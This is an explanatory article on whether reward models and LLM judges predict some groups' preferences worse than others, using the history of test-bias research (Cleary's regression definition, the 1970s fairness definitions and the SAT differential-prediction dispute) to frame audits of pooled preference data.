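# Do reward models and LLM judges predict some groups' preferences worse than others? What test bias research can tell us

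## What does it mean to predict one group's preferences worse than another's?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses, and each score is meant to track how much people would like the response. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a developer instructs to rate a response or pick the better of two. Developers use both in place of human opinions, which are slow and expensive to collect. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a rough division of labor in which researchers train language models with reward models and evaluate them with LLM judges.

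A score from a reward model or LLM judge may predict some people's preferences better than others'. Since the 1960s, psychologists and education researchers have studied whether admissions and hiring tests predict later performance equally well for different groups. Much of what they learned applies here too, but "predicts worse" has at least three meanings, and a model can predict two groups' preferences equally well in one sense but not in another.

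### From human choices to a score

The data consist of prompts, pairs of responses, and people's choices between them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the one they prefer. Frick and colleagues drew 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. A little over half the prompts were in English, and the rest were in more than a hundred other languages. Other data sets come from paid raters or experts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, also lists other AI systems and automatic checkers as possible sources.

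To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

The difference *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) is the reward margin. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts this margin into the predicted probability that *a* is preferred to *b*. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

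A reward model usually starts as a language model that the developer alters to output a single number instead of text. For each pair in the data, the training procedure computes the margin between the chosen and the rejected response, and then a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the formula gave that choice a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave 12%. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, where logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a number.

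The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any of the probabilities, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

An LLM judge doesn't need this fitting, although some developers train judges for the task. The developer writes instructions, inserts the prompt and the two responses, and reads the verdict from the judge's output. A judge provides a margin if it returns ratings, but not if it returns only a verdict.

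During training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. In evaluation, a judge compares the answers of different systems, and the systems are ranked by the share of comparisons they win.

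As Frick and colleagues point out, fully testing a reward model means training a new language model with it and seeing whether people like the result, which takes a great deal of time and money. A faster and less expensive test is the agreement rate, the share of response pairs that the model ranks the same way a person did. Frick and colleagues exclude votes that declared a tie when they compute it. Their figure is an average over thousands of voters, so it can hide large differences among them.

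### Lines, slopes and errors

Test researchers have a small vocabulary for this kind of prediction, and a made-up college shows most of it. Applicants take a test scored from 0 to 100, and a year later each student has a grade average between 0 and 4. The score is the predictor and the grade average is the criterion, the outcome it should predict. Suppose the straight line that best fits the data, the regression line, is

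grade = 1.0 + 0.02 × score

A student who scores 60 has an expected grade of 2.2, and a student who scores 80 has an expected grade of 2.6. The slope, 0.02, is the gain in expected grade for each extra point on the test. The intercept, 1.0, sets the height of the line.

Now suppose that students from one region follow a line with the same slope but an intercept of 1.2. Those who score 60 earn an average grade of 2.4, so a college that expects 2.2 underpredicts their grades. If the region's slope were instead 0.01, scoring ten points higher on the test would go with only a tenth of a grade point more, and the score would be less useful for predicting who does well there.

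Chance affects both the predictor and the criterion. A student who scores 78 on Monday might score 83 on Thursday. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, gives the classical account, in which an observed score is a true score plus an independent random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is not random error. If test scores have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8.

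With a reward model, the margin is the predictor and a person's choice is the criterion. The criterion is noisy here too: *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among the people who labeled data for OpenAI. Because a person chooses either *a* or *b*, the straight line predicts the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing *a* divided by the chance of choosing *b*. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and whether that line fits everyone is an empirical question.

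### Groups of people and groups of texts

Research on reward models uses the word "group" in two senses, and claims about each need different evidence. A rater group is a set of people who state preferences, such as women, Kenyans or people over 55. A text group is a set of texts that share an author group, a subject or a dialect, such as answers written in African American English or sentences about Muslims.

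Some papers study both. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often reward models rank responses as users from different demographic groups did. A separate experiment tests which answers to controversial questions the reward models score highest, when each answer represents some group's perspective. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares rewards with the opinions that demographic groups gave in surveys, and also uses collections of stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers to the question of who planted the bomb: the Muslim, the Christian, or that nobody can tell. This test doesn't depend on raters' preferences, because the people who built the collection had already labeled one of the answers as the stereotype.

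A result in one sense does not carry over to the other. Suppose raters of every background mark down answers in a certain dialect. A reward model that learned this habit would agree equally well with every rater group and still score answers in that dialect lower. A model can also treat every dialect alike but agree much more with younger raters than with older ones.

### How pooling can fail a minority

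One shared model could serve some groups of raters badly even if nobody is prejudiced or careless, because its input does not identify who is choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is a standard example, because developers pool many people's choices anonymously.

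Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. Eighty percent of raters belong to a group that prefers A nine times in ten. The other 20% belong to a group that prefers B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give the general version. The pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, each weighted by the group's share of the feedback, and the usual training penalty is smallest when the model reproduces that average. In the example a well-fitted reward model would give A a margin of about 1.05. Fitted to the larger group alone, the margin would be about 2.2, and fitted to the smaller group alone about −2.2.

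Since A has the higher score, the model always ranks A first. This ranking matches 90% of the larger group's choices and 10% of the smaller group's, or 74% overall. No single ranking does better, because putting B first would match only 26%. Collecting more choices from the same mix of people would not improve the match.

An auditor also can't tell from the 74% alone whether anything is wrong. A population in which every person prefers A 74% of the time would produce the same pooled data, and a model that ranks A first would agree equally with everyone in it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a similar formal result that the underlying mix of preferences cannot be recovered when raters are of different types and the data contain only choices between two responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work showing that disagreement among raters can come from different values as well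 as from error. An auditor needs to know who made which choice to tell the two populations apart.

Smaller majorities can have the same effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, and argues that training on the average would favor directness. Even if the average favors directness only slightly, a system that returns the higher-scoring response will be direct every time.

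Pooling people's choices also discards information about how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the alternatives. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families, perhaps 80% of them. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. With invented numbers, if leaving out the grant benefits each of the 80% by 1 point and harms each of the others by 10, the average effect is a loss of 1.2 points per customer, even though 80% of customers prefer the response that leaves it out.

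Chakraborty and colleagues also simulated this mechanism. They used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model's accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%, about chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the first group rose by only about five points over the whole range.

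The total accuracy reported in the paper also falls, from 69% to 57%, but that figure weights the two groups equally. If they were weighted by their actual ten-to-one shares, total accuracy would still be 69%, so a developer who tested the model on people drawn in the same proportions as the training data would not have noticed a problem.

These examples show a possible mechanism, but not that its effect is nearly this large among real people. The experimenters made the simulated raters differ, and the two groups in the 80/20 example have opposite preferences on the only pair. Real groups agree about many responses. Suppose the groups in the example had opposite preferences on one pair in ten and, on the rest, both favored the same response and chose it 90% of the time. The model would then agree with 90% of the larger group's choices and 82% of the smaller group's, a gap of 8 points instead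 of the original 80. Prompts may also contain clues about their writers, which would let a reward model adjust somewhat. Measuring the gaps in practice requires audits of real choices.

### Three things "worse" can mean

The simplest meaning is that the model's rankings match one group's less often than another's. Li and colleagues define a group's agreement rate as the share of response pairs judged by its members that the reward model ranks the same way they do. They measure disparity as the largest difference in this rate between any two groups. The measure is easy to compute and explain, but it also depends on things other than the model, such as how close the responses in each pair were and how consistently people answered. Test researchers use the term "differential validity" for a group difference in how strongly the predictor is related to the criterion.

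Groups can also have different regression lines, which test bias researchers call differential prediction. Suppose the reward margin is 2, so the formula predicts an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scored response. One group does choose it 88% of the time. Another group likes long answers more than the scores reflect, and chooses the higher-scored response 95% of the time when it is the longer one and 81% when it is the shorter. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, both groups have an agreement rate of 88%, and an audit of agreement would find no gap. But the model underpredicts the second group's liking for long answers, just as the college underpredicted the grades of students from one region. The slope can differ too, so that a group that chose the higher-scored response only 73% of the time at a margin of 2 would have a slope of about 0.5 instead of 1.

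Finally, the score may not mean the same thing across groups. Measurement invariance means that people or texts with the same true standing on what is measured have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally accurate and useful, but one is in Standard American English and the other is in African American English. If reward models regularly score answers in African American English lower, equal scores no longer indicate equal quality. NCME calls the corresponding fault in a test differential test functioning, where people from different groups with the same standing have different expected scores.

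This last meaning is the hardest to check because someone must first establish that the two answers are equally good. Agreement rates and regression lines require only scores and choices. Raters can't establish that the answers are equally good if they mark down the dialect themselves. In that case, a reward model could predict every group's choices equally well, with the same regression line for each group, and still give lower scores to equally good answers written in the dialect.

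## How do testing researchers decide whether a test is biased?

Testing researchers usually decide whether a test is biased by comparing different groups' regression lines, a practice that dates from the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination by employers and by institutions that receive federal money, and critics soon asked whether common hiring and admissions tests violated it. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) trace the mathematical work that followed, much of it published between 1966 and 1976. They found that this work included several of the fairness definitions that machine learning researchers proposed decades later, and many of the same disagreements.

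### Cleary's definition

The standard definition comes from T. Anne Cleary, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, the nonprofit that developed the SAT for US college admissions. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if it leads to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. To check for this, researchers fit one regression line to everybody and see whether its predictions are consistently too high or too low for some group. Cleary thought "unfair" was most apt when the predictions are too low. Her journal article, *Test Bias* (1968), explains that a college may then reject people who could have done the work.

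When Cleary began her study, there was some doubt that the SAT could predict how Black students would do at integrated colleges. An earlier study of Black scholarship applicants had found that SAT scores did not separate those who graduated from those who dropped out. Cleary compared the regression of college grades on SAT scores for Black and white students on the same campuses, adding high school rank as a predictor where she could get it.

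Cleary had difficulty identifying Black students because most colleges kept no record of race, and administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had. At one college with about 10,000 full-time students, she identified 148 as Black. At another, two people independently looked through identification photographs, a third settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. There she drew one random sample of white students and another that matched the Black students' courses and year of study, so that differences between curricula would not be mistaken for differences between groups.

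At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, but the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favor there. She warned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion. With so few Black students, she could also easily have missed a modest difference at the eastern colleges. Later, much larger studies also found overprediction for Black students, and researchers still dispute the reasons.

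### One equation for two groups

Cleary used analysis of covariance, a technique for comparing groups after adjusting for another variable. Researchers now usually fit a single equation to both groups:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG + e

Y is the criterion, X is the test score, G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, and e is the part of Y that the equation doesn't explain. Setting G to 0 gives the reference group's line, b0 + b1X, and setting it to 1 gives the focal group's line, (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)X. The difference between the slopes is b3, and the difference between the heights of the lines at a score of 0 is b2. If chance could easily account for both b2 and b3, the researcher has no evidence against a common line. Under the 1999 US professional standards, reproduced in *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006), researchers who study differential prediction should run an analysis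 of this kind or fit a separate equation for each group.

If b3 is zero and b2 is not, the lines are parallel, and a common line errs in the same direction for a group at every score. If b3 isn't zero, the size of the error depends on the score. The lines may cross within the range of real scores, or they may meet outside that range, so that one group's line is higher at every real score and the gap only widens or narrows.

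Take the made-up college again, and suppose that city students follow the line

grade = 1.0 + 0.02 × score

while rural students follow

grade = 1.6 + 0.01 × score

The two lines cross at a score of 60, where both give a grade of 2.2. If the groups are the same size and their scores are spread out in the same way, the best common line is halfway between:

grade = 1.3 + 0.015 × score

The common line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for rural students who score 80, but they average 2.4. For those who score 40, it predicts 1.9, but they average 2.0. The college therefore overpredicts the grades of its strongest rural applicants and underpredicts those of its weakest.

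If the average score is 60, these errors cancel and the mean error for rural students is zero, so an auditor who looked only at the mean error would miss them. Looking only at b2 would also be misleading. In this example b2 is 0.6, which is large on a four-point scale, but it describes students who score 0, and there may be none. When slopes differ, b2 can't be interpreted without knowing where the zero of the scale lies. Subtracting 60 from every score before fitting the equation, for example, would change b2 to zero and leave b3 at −0.01.

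Group size also affects these errors. If rural students made up only a tenth of the class, the common line would lie much closer to the city line. It would overpredict by 0.18 for rural students who score 80 and underpredict by 0.02 for city students with the same score. This is another form of the pooling problem from the previous section, because the error is much larger for each student in the smaller group.

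### Averages and correlations

Under Cleary's definition, a difference in average scores is not bias. If everyone follows the first line above, city applicants who average 70 on the test will have an average grade of 2.4, and rural applicants who average 60 will have an average grade of 2.2. The test has predicted a real difference in grades. Camilli compares this to timing two groups of runners. An accurate stopwatch will show different average times if one group is faster on average. The timing would be biased if one group were timed with a watch that runs fast.

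The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), noted that people often define bias as a difference in average scores and called that definition unacceptable. Groups may differ in the quality of their schooling, for example, and the definition would treat the resulting score gap as a fault in the test. A test can also be biased when two groups have the same average score, because the lines relating scores to outcomes can still differ between them.

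Average differences between groups can still matter. Camilli wrote in 2006 that under US employment law, hiring one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest hiring rate usually counted as adverse impact, and the employer then had to show that the practice was related to the job. The regression comparison also assumes that the criterion is fair. If professors graded rural students unfairly harshly, a test that perfectly predicted those grades would pass.

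Comparing two groups' correlations is a poor substitute for comparing their regression lines, because a correlation doesn't depend on the line's intercept. Suppose that in both groups the standard deviation is 10 points for scores and 0.4 for grades, and the slope is 0.02. The correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of scores, divided by the standard deviation of grades, which is 0.02 × 10 / 0.4 = 0.5 in both groups. The correlations would be equal even if one group's line were 0.2 higher than the other's at every score.

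Two groups can also have different correlations when the same regression line fits both. If one group's scores had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, and its grades scattered around the line just as much as before, its correlation would fall to about 0.28, but a given score would still predict the same grade in either group. For this reason, testing researchers generally give more weight to differential prediction (whether the groups' lines differ) than to differential validity (whether their correlations differ).

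### The definitions of the 1970s

By the early 1970s, several researchers had decided that a common regression line was not enough to make selection fair. Flaugher (1973) counted four distinct models of fair selection in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*. To see the problem, suppose a test has only two results, high and low, and that 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed at a college, whichever group they come from. Sixty of 100 city applicants and 20 of 100 rural applicants score high, and the college admits every high scorer and nobody else.

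Among the city applicants, 56 would succeed if admitted, and the college admits 48 of them. Among the rural applicants, 32 would succeed, and the college admits 16 of them. The predictions are equally accurate for both groups at each score, but applicants who would succeed have an 86% chance of admission if they are from the city and a 50% chance if they are rural.

Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that the number of people admitted, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same for every group. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of admission whatever their group. Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, considered a rule that the same share of the people admitted from each group should succeed, though Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that he didn't advocate it.

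In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired each of the last two rules with its mirror image. Cole's rule is about people who would succeed, so its mirror image is that people who would fail should have the same chance of rejection in every group. The mirror image of Linn's rule is that the share of rejected people who would have failed should be the same in every group.

Machine learning researchers sort most of these definitions into three types, called sufficiency, separation and independence. Sufficiency means that among people with the same score or decision, the outcome is unrelated to group. Separation means that among people with the same outcome, the score or decision is unrelated to group. Independence means that the score or decision is unrelated to group among all people, whatever their outcomes. The table applies the definitions to the two hundred applicants.

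| Definition | What must be equal | City | Rural | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Expected outcome at each score (high; low) | 80%; 20% | 80%; 20% | Sufficiency |
| Linn | Success rate among those admitted | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |
| Linn's rule and its mirror image | Success rate among those admitted; failure rate among those rejected | 80%; 80% | 80%; 80% | Sufficiency |
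| Cole | Admission rate among those who would succeed | 86% | 50% | Equality of opportunity |
| Cole's rule and its mirror image | Admission rate among those who would succeed; rejection rate among those who would fail | 86%; 73% | 50%; 94% | Separation, or equalized odds |
| Thorndike | Number admitted divided by number who would succeed | 1.07 | 0.63 | None |
| Equal selection rates | Share of applicants admitted | 60% | 20% | Independence, or demographic parity |

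Linn's rule is satisfied here only because the test has two results. On a finer scale, city students who passed the cutoff would tend to pass it by more, and so would succeed more often, even if everyone followed the same regression line. Cleary's definition also doesn't always match sufficiency, because a regression line describes only the average outcome at each score, and two groups can have the same average but different spreads around it. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a person's choice between two responses, the average is the probability, so having a single curve for every group is equivalent to sufficiency.

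To satisfy Cole's rule by admitting 86% of the capable rural applicants, the college would have to admit about 57 of the 80 rural low scorers, chosen at random. Only 36% of the rural students it admitted would then succeed, compared with 80% of the city students. It would also reject 27% of the rural applicants who would fail, compared with 73% of the city ones. The mirror image of Cole's rule, which requires those two rejection rates to be equal, would still be badly violated, but now in the opposite direction. Petersen and Novick considered it a fatal defect that an employer gets different cutoffs by applying the same logic to success and to failure.

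### Why the definitions conflict

Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that the conflict was general. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, he restated the definitions as conditions on three correlations: between group and score, between group and criterion, and between score and criterion. Write these as corr(G,X), corr(G,Y) and corr(X,Y). The four conditions he considered are

corr(G,X) = corr(G,Y) / corr(X,Y)

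corr(G,X) = corr(G,Y)

corr(G,X) = corr(G,Y) × corr(X,Y)

corr(G,X) = 0

The first line is Cleary's definition. It holds when group and criterion are uncorrelated after controlling for the score, so prediction errors are unrelated to group. The second line is Thorndike's definition. The third holds when group and score are uncorrelated after controlling for the criterion, so it corresponds to separation, and the last corresponds to independence. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that these matches depend on the variables following a joint normal distribution.

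Suppose the correlation between group and criterion is 0.2 and the correlation between score and criterion is 0.5. The four conditions then require the correlation between group and score to be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, respectively, so a test can meet at most one of them. The first condition divides the correlation between group and criterion by corr(X,Y), the second leaves it unchanged, and the third multiplies it by corr(X,Y). These three agree only if the test predicts the criterion perfectly or the criterion is unrelated to group. If the criterion is unrelated to group, the fourth condition agrees as well.

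Cleary's condition has the odd consequence that the less accurate a test is, the more strongly its scores must be related to group membership. If the correlation between score and criterion were below 0.2 in this example, the required correlation between score and group would be greater than 1, which no test could meet. For hiring, Camilli cites a review in which Black and white applicants differed by about one standard deviation on cognitive ability tests, while Black and white workers differed by only about a third of one on measures of job performance. One would expect this pattern if both groups shared a regression line and the test's correlation with performance within each group was about one-third, so a test could meet Cleary's condition and still look plainly unfair by Thorndike's standard.

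Thorndike's condition is the geometric mean of the conditions above and below it, and Darlington called it a compromise that "may end up satisfying nobody." Machine learning researchers later proved that sufficiency, separation and independence conflict in similar ways. In 2016 they argued over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Hutchinson and Mitchell see the same dispute in testing papers from the 1970s.

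### Is the test unfair, or the way people use it?

These researchers disagree partly about what "fair" applies to. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn took the test as given and looked for fair ways to use it.

A good practical argument supports Cleary's side. A test publisher often doesn't know who will use its test or how many places they will have to fill. But it can compare regression lines without choosing a cutoff, and if the lines differ, it can look for the reason and revise the test. If fairness depended entirely on how a test is used, a publisher could leave a defective test alone and expect every college to correct for it. The regression approach also avoids the inconsistency that bothered Petersen and Novick, because predicting failure from a score is the same calculation as predicting success.

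But a regression line depends on the criterion and the people who take the test, as well as on the test itself. Cleary found the same test, the SAT, unbiased at two colleges and slightly biased at a third. Camilli concludes that people should call the selection procedure, rather than the test, fair or unfair. Even if the lines are identical, the test's mistakes hurt a low-scoring group more, as they did the capable rural applicants. Camilli cites evidence about minority law students who would have been rejected if admission had depended only on test scores and grades. Between 72% and 88% of them went on to pass the bar exam.

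Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist who wrote a well-known defense of mental tests, replied in 1980 that every alternative to choosing the applicants with the highest predicted performance is a quota, and that only this policy maximizes the benefit to society. Camilli answers that whether it does depends on how one defines the benefit. Petersen and Novick had suggested making that definition explicit. The institution would assign a value to each of the four possible results (admitting someone who succeeds or fails, and rejecting someone who would have succeeded or failed) and set the cutoffs that give the highest total. The method is coherent, but someone has to choose the values, and people disagree about them as much as about fairness.

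Research on formal definitions largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that this research had produced no agreed way to determine whether a test is fair. Comparing regression lines outlasted the other approaches, and in 1993 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported that most testing experts preferred it. Meade and Tonidandel (2010) argue in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary* that other workplace psychologists had come to rely on it too much, and that a difference between the lines does not by itself show that something is wrong with the test.

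Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Once researchers have specified the criterion and the population, it is a factual question whether the same score predicts the same outcome for two groups, but the fairness of the resulting errors depends on how people use the score.

The distinction matters for reward models because developers use the same score in several ways. For groups of raters, an auditor can compare the lines that predict each group's choices from the reward margin, and like a test publisher, the auditor doesn't need to know a cutoff. For groups of texts, the 1970s definitions apply once a developer uses the score to select texts. If a developer keeps only responses above a certain reward, then under Cole's rule, good answers in one dialect should be as likely to be kept as good answers in another. Reinforcement learning favors the highest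 scores, so a slope difference that averages out over a test set, like the one for rural students, could do most of its harm at the top of the scale.

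## What did decades of test data show, and why is it disputed?

By the late 1990s, most testing researchers considered the question of predictive bias settled. Slopes hardly differed between groups. Where intercepts differed, the common line usually overpredicted the grades or job performance of minority groups, as it had for Black students at Cleary's third college. George Temp (1971) compared Black and white freshmen at 13 colleges and found that a single equation often did not fit both groups. But when he applied the equation for white students to Black students, the predicted grades were about the same as the grades they earned, or higher.

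Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, list studies with similar results for Latino workers in the United States, Turkish and North African workers in the Netherlands, and Black South Africans. They also quote a 1998 review of 85 years of hiring research, which reported "a lack of predictive bias for minorities and women." But they argue that the agreement among these findings might come from a flaw in the usual statistical test. Their paper began an ongoing dispute, much of it about a single set of SAT data.

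### How artifacts create and hide differences

Aguinis and colleagues simulated data on workers using regression lines they had set, ran the usual regression comparison, and counted how often it was right. They tested 3,185,000 combinations of sample size, group size, reliability and other conditions, using almost 16 billion samples. The comparison tended to miss real slope differences and to find intercept differences in favor of the minority group where there might be none. Together, these errors would produce the old consensus even if it were wrong.

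Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, later set out the algebra. They start from the classical account of an observed score X, with T for the true score and E for the error, and let the criterion Y depend on T:

X = T + E

Y = β0 + β1T + e

Here e contains everything else that affects the criterion. A college can't see true scores, so it fits a line to the observed ones. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The random error contributes nothing to the covariance but adds to the variance, which makes the slope smaller. The intercept follows because a regression line passes through the group's averages. For each group,

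b1 = β1r + ν

b0 = β0 + (β1 − b1)μ

where r is the test's reliability in that group and μ is the group's average score. The last term in the slope, ν, is the covariance between T and e divided by the variance of X. It is zero if the other influences on grades are unrelated to true scores.

Suppose two groups have exactly the same true line. One standard deviation on the test is worth 0.5 grade points, the reliability is 0.8, and ν is zero. The observed slope is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in both groups. Set the reference group's average score at 0 and the focal group's at −0.8, so that the groups are 0.8 standard deviations apart. The difference between the observed intercepts is

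(0.5 − 0.4) × (−0.8) = −0.08

The focal group's line is 0.08 grade points lower, though the true lines are identical. Suppose two students both score 0. The one from the reference group is average for that group. The other is well above the focal group's average, probably partly through luck, so that student's expected true score is −0.16. The expected grade is therefore lower by half of 0.16, or 0.08 points.

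This difference does not reflect how true scores relate to grades. But a college has only the observed scores, so it would still overpredict the focal group's grades by 0.08 if it used the reference group's line.

For a test as reliable as the SAT, the effect should be smaller. Camara, Liu and Mattern (2025), in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*, give a reliability of 0.96 for the total score, which would reduce the spurious difference to 0.016. But reliability depends on how widely scores vary. At a college where the standard deviation of scores is half as large, the same random error would lower the reliability to 0.84. Aguinis and Culpepper cite a 2019 analysis in which nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences lost significance when the researchers allowed for measurement error, but most did not.

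Unequal reliability can make equal slopes look different. If the true slope is 0.5 in both groups but the reliability is 0.9 in one and 0.7 in the other, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.35. It can also hide a real difference. True slopes of 0.5 and 0.6, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, both give an observed slope of 0.45.

Omitted variables are harder to deal with because nobody has a full list of them. Say a college gives extra tutoring to focal-group students, and most of it goes to those who arrive least prepared. The tutoring raises grades most where true scores are lowest, so ν is negative. If ν is −0.05 for the focal group in the example above, its observed slope falls to 0.35, and the spurious part of the intercept difference grows to −0.12. The tutoring also raises the group's average grade, which increases β0 and shifts the line back up.

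High schools may be an omitted variable of this kind. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, point out that the usual studies don't separate students' characteristics from those of their schools. Test scores may overpredict Black and Hispanic students' college grades partly because a larger share of these students come from high schools whose graduates, whatever their race, do worse in college than their scores predict. In that case, an equation that includes race but not high school would attribute some of the schools' effect to race.

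### Range restriction and low power

A college learns the first-year grades only of students who enroll, and selective colleges enroll few students with low scores. The resulting narrower spread of scores, called range restriction, lowers the correlation between scores and grades, but it does not necessarily change the regression line. If a college selected students only on the predictors in the equation, and the relationship is linear, the line is the same for enrolled students as for all applicants.

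But colleges also read essays and recommendations. An applicant who gets in with a low score probably had something else in her favor, and will tend to earn better grades than the rejected low scorers would have. This makes the line relating scores to grades too flat among enrolled students. If the college weighs those other qualities differently for two groups, selection can create or hide a difference in slope between them.

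Range restriction also reduces statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference, and small samples reduce it much more. Aguinis and colleagues cite a review of 86 hiring studies from 1983 to 1994 in which the median sample was 113 people. A study of that size will usually miss a modest slope difference, so many such studies without significant results are only weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

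Even a very large study can have low power if one group is small. In 1999 Maria Rotundo and Paul Sackett compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers and found no slope difference. The precision of such a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group, so theirs was about as precise as one with 2,260 people in each group. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size its own figures suggested. To raise the chance to 80%, it would have needed about 32,000 Black and 90,000 white workers, and much more reliable ratings of their performance.

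They put the power of a second comparison in the same study, with 6,296 Black workers, at only 5.1%. Missing a difference here would hardly be a flaw, because the calculation assumed that the true difference was almost nothing. The correlation between test scores and performance was 0.15 for white workers and 0.14 for Black workers. At the usual significance level, a study will report a difference 5% of the time even when none exists, so power near 5% is unsurprising for a difference this small.

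Audits of reward models have the same problem. If only a few hundred choices come from one rater group, the estimated slope for that group will be uncertain, even if the whole data set contains tens of thousands.

### The College Board's data

Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, responded with real data. They worked for the College Board, which owns the SAT, and had records of more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. They predicted first-year grades from SAT scores and high school grades, then measured how much more of the variance in grades they could explain by letting the equation differ between groups. Separate intercepts added between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points, depending on the groups and on the corrections for artifacts. Separate slopes added another 0.1 to 1.3 points. They called the differences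 minimal. The common line overpredicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students, as in earlier research, and underpredicted women's grades.

They also published detailed tables for each college, which let their critics check the work. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, reproduced the original results almost exactly. They then examined each cohort (one year's entering class at one college) instead of only the average. The table gives their estimates for students with average test scores and high school grades. The last column gives ranges because the equation had four predictors (high school grades and three SAT sections), each with its own slope.

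| Comparison | Average gap in first-year grades | Standard deviation of the gap between cohorts | Cohorts with a significant intercept difference | Cohorts with a significant slope difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.15 | 0.05 | 81% | 4–22% |
| Black compared with white students | −0.19 | 0.09 | 62% | 13–40% |
| Hispanic compared with white students | −0.10 | 0.07 | 41% | 13–25% |

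Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5% of cohorts. Most of the percentages are well above that, even though the average cohort had only about 120 Black or 135 Hispanic students, too few to detect many real differences.

Aguinis and colleagues found that sample size, range restriction, differences in the groups' average scores and several other artifacts explained some of the variation between cohorts, but about 29% of the variance in the two ethnic intercept gaps remained. They concluded that results from one college do not carry over to another, and that averaging across colleges hides this. Temp made a similar point in 1971. He found no conclusion that held for all 13 colleges he studied, and he urged admissions officers to study their own students.

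But the gaps vary more in size than in direction, and the critics' estimates support the old consensus about direction. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with the averages and standard deviations in the table, Black students with average scores earn lower grades than comparable white students in about 98% of cohorts. The same is true of Hispanic students in about 92% of cohorts.

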